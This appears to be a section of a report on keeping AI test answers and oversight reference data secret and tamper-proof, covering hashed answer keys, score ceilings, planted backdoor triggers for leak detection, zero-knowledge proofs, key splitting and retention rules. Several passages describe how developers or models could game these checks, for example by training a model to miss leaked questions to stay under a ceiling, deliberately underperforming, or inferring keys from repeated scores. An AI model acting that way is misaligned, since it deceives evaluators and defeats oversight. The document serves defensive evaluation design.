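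Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposes protecting the answers to a dangerous test the way websites protect passwords. The protocol needs several experts and an auditor, who never receives the answers in readable form:

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, and hashes each answer with its question as the salt. The expert sends the auditor the questions and the hashes.
2. The auditor sends the questions, without the hashes, to the other experts. They answer the ones they are confident about, hash their answers in the same way, and send those hashes back.
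3. The auditor discards every question that too few experts answered, and every question where their hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashes. Anyone can now put a question to a model, hash its answer, and see whether the result is identical to the published hash.

The third step lets the auditor check an answer key without reading it. If one expert makes a mistake, the hashes usually won't match. But they also won't match when one expert writes "E. coli" and another writes "Escherichia coli", so the auditor will throw away some good questions.

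A thief can hash guesses too, so the hash has to be slow. With the settings Bricman suggests, one core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash a minute. An honest tester can grade 200 answers on one core in a little over three hours. Here is how long a thief would need to try every possible answer to a single question:

| Type of answer | Possible answers | One core | 1,000 cores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
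| Yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| A place name from a known list | 10,000 | 1 week | 10 minutes |
| An eight-digit number | 100 million | 190 years | 69 days |

Each question serves as the salt for its own answer, so the thief has to start again for every question. Cracking a test with 200 place names would take 1,000 cores about a day and a half, and a criminal group could afford to rent that many cores.

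Bricman concludes that answers should be "obscure, yet unambiguous", but few answers are both. An answer that two experts would write identically usually comes from a fairly short list, such as place names, genes or common chemicals. An explanation of why a laboratory step fails is much harder to guess, but two experts would almost never word it the same way. Long numbers meet both requirements, so the method would suit FrontierMath well, but mathematical answers are rarely dangerous, and few dangerous questions have a long number as their answer. Bricman suggests asking for a molecule's structure in SMILES, a notation that writes it as a line of text. This could work, though the same molecule can often be written in several valid ways, and the experts would have to agree on one. The paper reports no experiments, so nobody knows how many suitable questions experts could write about a dangerous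 subject.

Guessing gets much faster with a capable model. Suppose a model rarely ranks the right place first but usually ranks it in the top 100. One core can then find the answer in at most 100 minutes instead of a week. Without the hashes, the thief would have 100 possibilities and no way to tell which was right.

Bricman accepts that this confirmation would be valuable to a criminal, but replies that the model must already have known something about the answer, and that the aim is to make an attack expensive enough that criminals look elsewhere. This argument is less convincing now than it was in 2023, because models keep getting better at guessing and computing keeps getting cheaper, while an auditor can't take back hashes that people have already downloaded. The auditor also can't change the answers the way people change leaked passwords, because the answers describe facts.

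Even if nobody cracks the hashes, the questions are still readable, which may be hazardous in itself, and a developer can lie about the score. The method works only for developers who honestly want to know what their models can do.

### A ceiling on honest scores

*CapBencher*, presented at ICML in 2026, aims more to show when a model has trained on a test's answers than to hide them. The test maker rewrites each question so that it has several correct answers, picks one at random, and publishes only that one. For example, "What is 17 × 6?" becomes "Work out 17 × 6, then add either 1 or 2." Both 103 and 104 are correct, and a coin toss selects 104 for publication. Even a model that does every sum correctly has only a 50 percent chance of matching each published answer, so it should score about 50 percent on the whole test.

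A score well above 50 percent is therefore evidence of a leak. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation of a perfect model's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

A score of 56 percent is almost four standard deviations above the ceiling. An honest model would do that well less than once in 10,000 tests.

The paper supports the method with theory and experiments, and reports that it detected this kind of cheating accurately across a range of tests, models and training methods. It also reports that the rewritten tests ranked models in the same order as before, which makes sense because the ceiling roughly halves every honest score. But the smaller gaps between scores make close comparisons harder. If two models would score 40 and 60 percent on an ordinary test, they would score about 20 and 30 percent with the ceiling, and the test would need about three times as many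 questions to separate them equally reliably.

The alarm also works much better for strong models than for weak ones. The formula for scores on a leaked test still applies, with a × c, the true ability times the ceiling, in place of a:

a × c + f × (m − a × c)

Suppose a quarter of the test leaks and models score 95 percent on the leaked questions. A model with a true ability of 90 percent sees its overall score rise from 45 to 57.5 percent, enough to flag the leak on a 1,000-question test. For a model with a true ability of 40 percent, the score rises from 20 to about 39 percent, which is still well under the ceiling.

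The weaker model's score is now more misleading than it would have been on an ordinary test. A reader who knows about the ceiling will double 39 percent and conclude that the model can answer 78 percent of such questions. On an ordinary test, the same leak would have raised its score only to about 54 percent. A developer who cheats could also train the model to miss some leaked questions so that its score stays just below the ceiling.

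The method also hides little. A reader who sees the published answer, 104, knows that 17 × 6 is either 102 or 103. An earlier version of the paper, *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers*, claims only that the method avoids fully disclosing the answers. Partial concealment may be enough for a mathematics test, but narrowing a dangerous answer to two possibilities would give most of it away.

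Other alarms can catch a weak model because they don't depend on its score reaching a ceiling. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), software rewords each question to slightly favor certain words. A model that trains on these questions picks up the same preference, which the test maker can measure. The researchers trained billion-parameter models from scratch and varied how many times the test appeared in the training data. The evidence of a leak grew with the number of repetitions and with the gain in score, and the method gave no signal when there was no leak. However, *STAMP Your Content* (2025) reports that this approach missed a leak when the watermark was moderately strong and the test appeared four times, while its own rival method caught it.

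*DyePack* (2025) plants backdoors in a test, which are triggers that draw particular responses from any model that trained on it. The test maker chooses these responses at random, and so can calculate how often a model that hadn't trained on the test would give them by luck. With eight triggers and ten possible responses to each, such a model would give the planted response to four or more triggers only about once in 200 tests.

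### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone of a claim and still keep a secret. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince a color-blind friend that their colors differ. He holds the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat this until she has answered 20 times. If the balls were the same color, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right all 20 times would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

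Cryptographers do the same with arithmetic. Software turns a calculation into a long list of equations, and the prover has secret numbers that satisfy all of them. She commits to the numbers so that she can't change them, then must pass random checks that almost certainly fail if any equation is false. A zk-SNARK packs this into a short file that anyone can check without contacting her. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that checking the file takes much less work than repeating the calculation, so a user doesn't need the developer's computers.

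*P4Bench*, another ICML 2026 paper, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, uses such proofs to publish problems while keeping the answers private. A developer's model solves a problem, the developer submits a proof that the answer is correct, and anyone can check the proof without learning the answer. The two kinds of problem are Boolean satisfiability, which involves finding true-or-false values that meet a long list of conditions, and the discrete logarithm problem, which involves finding an unknown exponent. An example of the second is finding the exponent x for which 3ˣ leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. Here x is 3, because 3³ is 27, and 27 = 3 × 7 + 6.

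Both kinds of problem can be very hard to solve, but anyone can check a solution by putting it back into the problem. The verifier therefore doesn't need an answer key that someone could steal. Zhao and colleagues found that the test could distinguish between leading models, and they describe the proofs as practical to make and check. But the method can't grade a question about history or virology, because there is no equation to put the answer into. The proof also doesn't show how the answer was found, so a developer could solve the problems with ordinary software and credit its model.

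### Proving that a particular model earned the score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer can prove that a model with secret weights gave certain answers to public questions. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, runs the test, and makes a proof for every output. The public can then work out the score and know that one fixed model produced it. Later, a customer who suspects that a company has switched models can ask it to prove that a particular answer came from weights with the same hash. The company can answer customers immediately and make these proofs only when challenged.

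The largest language model South and colleagues tested, a version of nanoGPT, had only 250,000 parameters. Proving a single token of its output took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte file called a proving key, although checking the proof took less than three seconds. On one machine, a 200-question multiple-choice test with one-token answers would take more than six days to prove, and a single 1,000-token answer would take about a month. The researchers acknowledge that these limits rule out the largest models.

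Proofs have become much faster since then. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) generates proofs for complete answers from GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 3. Liang and colleagues report proving times for models with up to 13 billion parameters.

| Work | Model | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | One token | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds |
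| Gailly and colleagues | GPT-2 | A complete answer | 0.3 seconds per token | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| Gailly and colleagues | Gemma 3 | A complete answer | 0.7 seconds per token | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | How well the model predicts a given text | 131 seconds, main components only | Under 0.5 seconds |

Proving 200 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 39 hours at Gemma 3's speed. Gailly and colleagues reached 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over several machines, which would reduce this to under two hours. Liang and colleagues added up separate measurements of the main parts of the calculation instead of timing a complete proof, so their times aren't directly comparable. Predicting a given text takes less work than writing an answer because the model can process the whole text in one pass. No one has yet shown that a proof is practical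 for the largest commercial models.

A valid proof can still certify a contaminated score. South's method shows that certain weights produced the answers, but the developer might have trained those weights on the test. Liang and colleagues have the developer commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts. The developer then can't adjust the model to those texts, though it could have trained on them earlier if they had leaked. The auditor can use the same method to look for such a leak, by asking for proof of how well the model predicts a particular text. A suspiciously good prediction suggests that the model has memorized it.

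Proofs could also fix one weakness of hashed answers, which is that a developer can lie about its model's score. Bricman suggested that a developer might one day prove that a particular model, given the published questions, produced answers matching a certain number of the published hashes. The developer could still train the model to fail, though, and the proof would then correctly confirm the low score.

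None of this hides the questions from the developer, which has to run the model on them to make the proof. A tester who wants to reuse the questions still needs an enclave or multi-party computation.

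## How should AI overseers store their reference data?

A verifier that hides its reference data during a check still has to store that data between checks, often for years. The best way to store it depends partly on which data the verifier could replace after a leak. The table compares the three kinds of reference data on irreversibility, unlinkability and renewability, and on how a verifier can detect changes.

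| Reference data | Irreversibility | Unlinkability | Renewability | Protection against alteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voice enrollments | Possible while the key is safe | Possible with a different key at each company | The template, but not the voice | Signed hash that covers the account number |
| Behavioral baselines | Not possible for prompts and full answers | Rarely wanted for the model, useful for the prompts | Only while the original model is available | Signed hash, plus fresh samples from the model |
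| Held-out tests | Only for exact answers that are hard to guess | Little needed, but tests shouldn't share questions | Possible by writing new questions, at a cost | Signed hash, plus expert review of the answers |

As long as the key is safe, a bank can replace a stolen voice template and the thief gains little. The Illinois General Assembly was more pessimistic in its *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), which includes a finding that a person whose biometrics leak "has no recourse", whereas a Social Security number can be changed. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's national privacy regulators, is more careful in its *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024). It says that a leak of face templates may make them unsafe for further use, depending on the method, and that nobody can then repair the damage as they could with a password. Both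 are right about recordings and unprotected templates, but too pessimistic about a protected template whose key is still safe.

Hashing can't protect a behavioral baseline. The auditor has to send the prompts in readable form, and a model's answers vary, as recordings of a voice do, so their hashes wouldn't match. Overseers therefore have to rely on encryption and access controls alone. Unlinkability matters mainly for the prompts. If two overseers use the same ones, a leak at one spoils the check at the other, so each should write its own. Overseers can easily replace a leaked baseline while somebody still runs the original model, but they can't replace it once nobody does.

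A test maker can hash a test's answers but not its questions, and only if the answers are exact and hard to guess. If half of a new test comes from an old one, a leak of the old test exposes half of the new one. Writing new questions avoids this but takes experts' time. When a test of weapons knowledge leaks, a new test makes measurement possible again, but the dangerous facts in the leaked one stay public.

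### Detecting a changed reference

If an intruder changes one answer in a mathematics test's answer key from 4,512 to 4,521, every model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, and a person looking through the file probably wouldn't notice the change.

A signed hash would expose the change. The overseer adds a version number and date to the test file, hashes the file, and signs the hash with a secret key kept on another machine. Before each run, the testing software hashes the file again and checks the signature with the matching public key. The intruder can compute a new hash for the altered file but can't sign it without the secret key.

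Without the version number, an intruder could restore an old file that still has a valid signature but contains errors the overseer has since corrected. The version number prevents this only if the software knows which version is current.

The signed record for a voice template has to include the account number. Otherwise, an intruder who is also a customer could copy his own signed template into someone else's record. ISO/IEC's standard on biometric protection sets requirements for this link between a template and an identity, and the EDPB suggests signing face templates used at airports.

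A signature doesn't prove that an answer was right, and an insider with the signing key can sign a false file. Publishing each hash on the day of signing lets outsiders see that the reference has changed, though not whether the change was a correction or sabotage. The published hash of a whole secret test reveals nothing useful, because someone would have to guess the entire file to match it.

### Keeping the key away from the data

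In 2024, France's privacy regulator asked the EDPB whether airports could use face recognition to move passengers through security, baggage drop-off, lounges and boarding. The EDPB assessed whether four ways of storing passengers' face templates complied with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives biometric data special protection.

| Where the template is | Who controls access | Example of storage time | EDPB's conclusion |
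| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passenger's phone or a printout | Passenger | Until the passenger deletes it | Acceptable in principle, with safeguards |
| Airport database | Passenger, with a second key at the airport | A year after the last flight | Acceptable in principle, with safeguards and a good reason for the storage time |
| Airport database | Airport | 48 hours | Not acceptable |
| Airline's cloud storage | Airline or its cloud provider | As long as the customer has an account | Not acceptable |

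The second arrangement shows how split custody can work. The passenger's phone displays a code that contains her key but not her template. A machine at the checkpoint reads the code, sends the database only an index number, and gets her encrypted template back. It decrypts the template, compares it with her face, and passes on only the result. A thief who copied the database would still need the key from each passenger's phone to decrypt her template. The airport encrypts everything a second time with its own key. The EDPB adds that the checkpoint machine should keep no log of the templates.

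The EDPB rejected the third arrangement despite its 48-hour storage limit. One breach could expose every passenger in the database, and the EDPB thought slightly faster checks were too small a benefit to justify that risk. It also pointed out that the operator could later extend the limit. This reasoning depends heavily on the database's purpose, so it doesn't settle whether a bank may keep a central database to prevent fraud. The two rejected designs also search for each face among all the enrolled passengers, while the accepted ones compare it with a single template.

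Even with an acceptable design, an airport has to show that no less intrusive method would work as well. If nobody currently compares passengers' names with their identity documents at a checkpoint, the airport can't argue that face recognition speeds up that comparison.

A secret test has no passenger to hold the key, but several organizations can share it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979, using the fact that two points determine a line. Suppose the key is 7. The overseer picks a random slope, say 4, and gives each of three organizations one point on the line y = 4x + 7:

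- The testing institute gets (1, 11).
- An outside auditor gets (2, 15).
- A university gets (3, 19).

Any two organizations can draw the line through their points and find the key where x is 0. One point alone doesn't help, because a line can run from it to any key. (Real versions calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes every key equally likely.) A single disloyal insider therefore can't open the test, and if one organization loses its share, the others can still open it.

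Splitting the key protects the test only while it is stored. Once two organizations decrypt the test for a run, the machine that runs it has the whole test, unless they use an enclave.

ISO/IEC's standard doesn't cover general key management, so a bank that follows it still needs a separate policy on where to keep the keys. The EDPB asks airports to have such a policy and to log who opened biometric data and when. A log won't stop an insider from copying a file, but it can narrow down the suspects afterward. This only works if the insider can't edit the log, so the people who run the database shouldn't also run the log.

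### How much to keep, and for how long

If a bank deletes its enrollment recordings and keeps only templates, a thief who steals its data has no recordings to play back. But the bank has to ask every customer to enroll again when it changes its recognition network. Similarly, an auditor can store counts of a model's first words instead of complete answers, but then can't later apply a better test that needs the full text.

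By contrast, *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to AI testing for outside evaluators, recommends keeping full logs. It was written by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The logs include everything the model received, everything it answered, and the work of any second AI model that graded the answers. The guide also recommends recording the model's version, provider and all settings, since otherwise nobody may be able to interpret or reproduce the results.

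The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) offers practical support for this. The Alliance tested whether language models steer home buyers by race when recommending houses. It scored the answers automatically, but people also checked the raw data and found made-up content and faulty prompts that the scoring had missed. An evaluator who kept only the scores could not have found these problems.

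Full logs contain the test questions, so they need the same protection as the original file. If an overseer runs 200 questions three times on each of 30 models, the logs have 18,000 entries and 90 copies of every question. The overseer can replace each question in its everyday logs with a number and keep the text somewhere safer, but models often restate a question before answering it, so the answers need protection as well.

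Illinois law requires private companies to publish a retention schedule for voiceprints and to destroy each one once it has served its purpose or within three years of the customer's last contact, whichever comes first. A person can sue for at least $1,000 for a negligent violation and at least $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Under an amendment that took effect in August 2024, a company that repeatedly collects the same person's voiceprint in the same way owes that person at most one payment.

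The Illinois law has large gaps, however. It exempts government agencies and their contractors, as well as financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal privacy law. That act generally covers banks, so the best-known users of voice verification are probably exempt.

The EDPB wants automatic deletion that includes temporary copies and backups. It saw no evidence that airports needed to keep a template for a year after a passenger's last flight. It recommended the shortest possible retention period, with an option for passengers to choose their own.

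A fixed deadline for deletion makes less sense for a behavioral baseline, because the stored answers become more valuable when the developer withdraws the model. An overseer could instead delete them once the time for disputing its decision about the model has passed.

### Making a secret test last

The Illinois law and the GDPR protect information about people, so they don't cover a list of mathematics problems or a model's answers to trivia questions. The official testing guidance for such data is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft guide to automated tests of language models, which the institute released in January 2026. The NFHA letter cites a practice in the draft that deals with contamination. The International Network builds on the draft and advises evaluators that keeping questions, answers or both private can reduce the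 risk of contamination.

Test makers have reasons not to rely on a developer's promises. Trask and colleagues, who include staff of MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute, note that prompts can accidentally end up in later training data even when a contract forbids it and the developer has agreed not to log them. They cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. Rajore and colleagues cite another study, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 tests to OpenAI's models through services that didn't rule out training on them. This exposure doesn't show that OpenAI trained on any particular item.

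NIST's testing program asks for datasets that nobody else can get. An evaluator who has only an ordinary test can still hold part of it back. The International Network recommends dividing a test into three parts with no questions in common: two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20 to 30 percent only for the final run. For a 200-question test, that might mean 3, 147 and 50 questions. These proportions are a rule of thumb, and a very large test needs a smaller share for adjustments.

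Holding back 50 of the 200 questions until the final run is mainly meant to keep evaluators from fooling themselves, since someone who keeps adjusting the prompts until the score goes up may have found settings that suit only the questions they used. It also keeps the developer from seeing those 50 questions before the final run. However, a score based on fewer questions is less precise. At a score of 40 percent, the standard error is about 7 points with 50 questions, compared with 3.5 with all 200. If the final run takes place on the developer's servers, the 50 questions are no longer secret, so an evaluator who plans four such runs should prepare four separate sets.

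Every score the developer receives also gives away a little of the answer key. A score on 200 questions has 201 possible values, so it contains at most log₂ 201, or about 7.7 bits of information. A key to 200 true-or-false questions contains up to 200 bits. In theory, then, a developer could need as few as 27 scores to learn all of it. Here is what changes if the evaluator rounds each score to the nearest 5 percent:

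| | Exact score | Rounded score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible values | 201 | 21 |
| Most information per run | 7.7 bits | 4.4 bits |
| Fewest runs that could reveal the key | 27 | 46 |
| Most information from three runs | 23 bits | 13 bits |

Rounding the score removes little useful information, since the score is already uncertain by several points, but it also less than doubles the number of runs a developer needs. A strict limit on runs is much more effective. For voices, the coarsest result a system can give is a yes or no, and the EDPB accepted only designs that pass nothing else to the company running the checkpoint.

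### Planning for a leak

A bank that loses recordings, not just protected templates, has to move the affected customers to another kind of check, which is much easier if one already exists. The EDPB asks airports to offer an alternative to passengers who refuse face recognition or whom the system wrongly rejects, and such an alternative would also help after a breach.

An overseer should collect spare baselines before the developer can withdraw the model. At the prices Fang and colleagues reported for their trivia questions, ten spare baselines would cost about $12. Each should have its own prompts and its own encryption key, so that using one doesn't expose the rest.

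When a test leaks, the overseer has to start a new version and stop comparing new scores with old ones. The International Network recommends clear version numbers so that every result can be traced to the exact test that produced it. To find out whether the new version is harder, the overseer can run a few models on both versions. It should choose models finished before the leak, because newer ones may have been trained on the old questions.

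The model that grades the answers may become unavailable too. NFHA calls this a significant operational problem and recommends a written plan for replacing the grader. If the overseer has kept the full answers, the new grader can mark them again, and the overseer can see how much the two graders' judgments differ. This is a good reason to keep the answers as well as the scores, at least until the change is complete.

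### Who checks a secret reference?

The main argument against this secrecy is that it hides mistakes and gives too much power to whoever holds the data. Epoch AI's revision of FrontierMath showed how many errors can survive in a test that few people can read. Reuel and colleagues list accessible test data as a good practice because other researchers need it to reproduce and criticize the results.

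Some of the worst faults in a test are omissions. NFHA and the 17 organizations that signed its letter argue that current tests weren't designed to catch the kinds of discrimination AI can produce in housing, such as steering buyers toward certain areas. Their argument is about tests in general, not secret ones. But secrecy makes omissions harder to catch, because a civil rights group that could see that a public test has no questions on steering must rely on the keeper of a secret test to notice the gap.

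The concern about power is also reasonable. NIST would select the tests, hold the data, run the models and publish the ranking, and it hopes to expand the program to hundreds of tasks and datasets. Someone in that position could help a favored company by showing it a few questions, and competitors would struggle to prove it. NIST promises to test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, which removes one opportunity for favoritism. But it still chooses which datasets to accept in the early phases, based on how easy they are to add and how much impact it expects them to have.

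Outside audits answer part of the objection. An auditor who reads a random sample can find faulty questions, but judging questions one at a time is a poor way to find missing ones. Rajore and colleagues also describe an audit in which software examines the entire test inside an enclave or through multi-party computation, and the auditor sees only the result. An auditor could use this to count the questions about housing or check whether those questions cover every group the law protects, but would still have to know what to look for. Rajore and colleagues acknowledge that their audits may miss problems and that private data are harder for other researchers to use.

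A keeper can also be open about almost everything except the questions. A secret test could meet all 14 criteria that Reuel and colleagues list for good test design, such as defining the ability the test measures, involving experts, and reporting how people and random guessing score. The keeper could also publish a few sample questions and give developers a way to challenge a result.

Publishing a test after its retirement lets anyone look for errors and recalculate old scores. If the keeper published a hash of the test at the start, outsiders can also confirm that the released test is the one it used. A keeper who knows that outsiders will eventually read the questions has a strong reason to write them carefully and apply them fairly. Reuel and colleagues already ask test makers to announce when they stop maintaining a test, which would be a natural time to release it. The release may come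 too late for a developer that lost a contract over a bad question, so it works best together with earlier audits.

This remedy isn't available for voice templates or weapons tests. A bank can let outsiders measure how often its system rejects people of different ages, sexes and accents without showing them anyone's template. The EDPB recommends regular checks for this kind of bias at airports, with staff who can step in when the system fails. For a weapons test, a few auditors with security clearance have to take the public's place. They should come from organizations that don't depend on the keeper for money or access, and at least one auditor should hold a share of the key.
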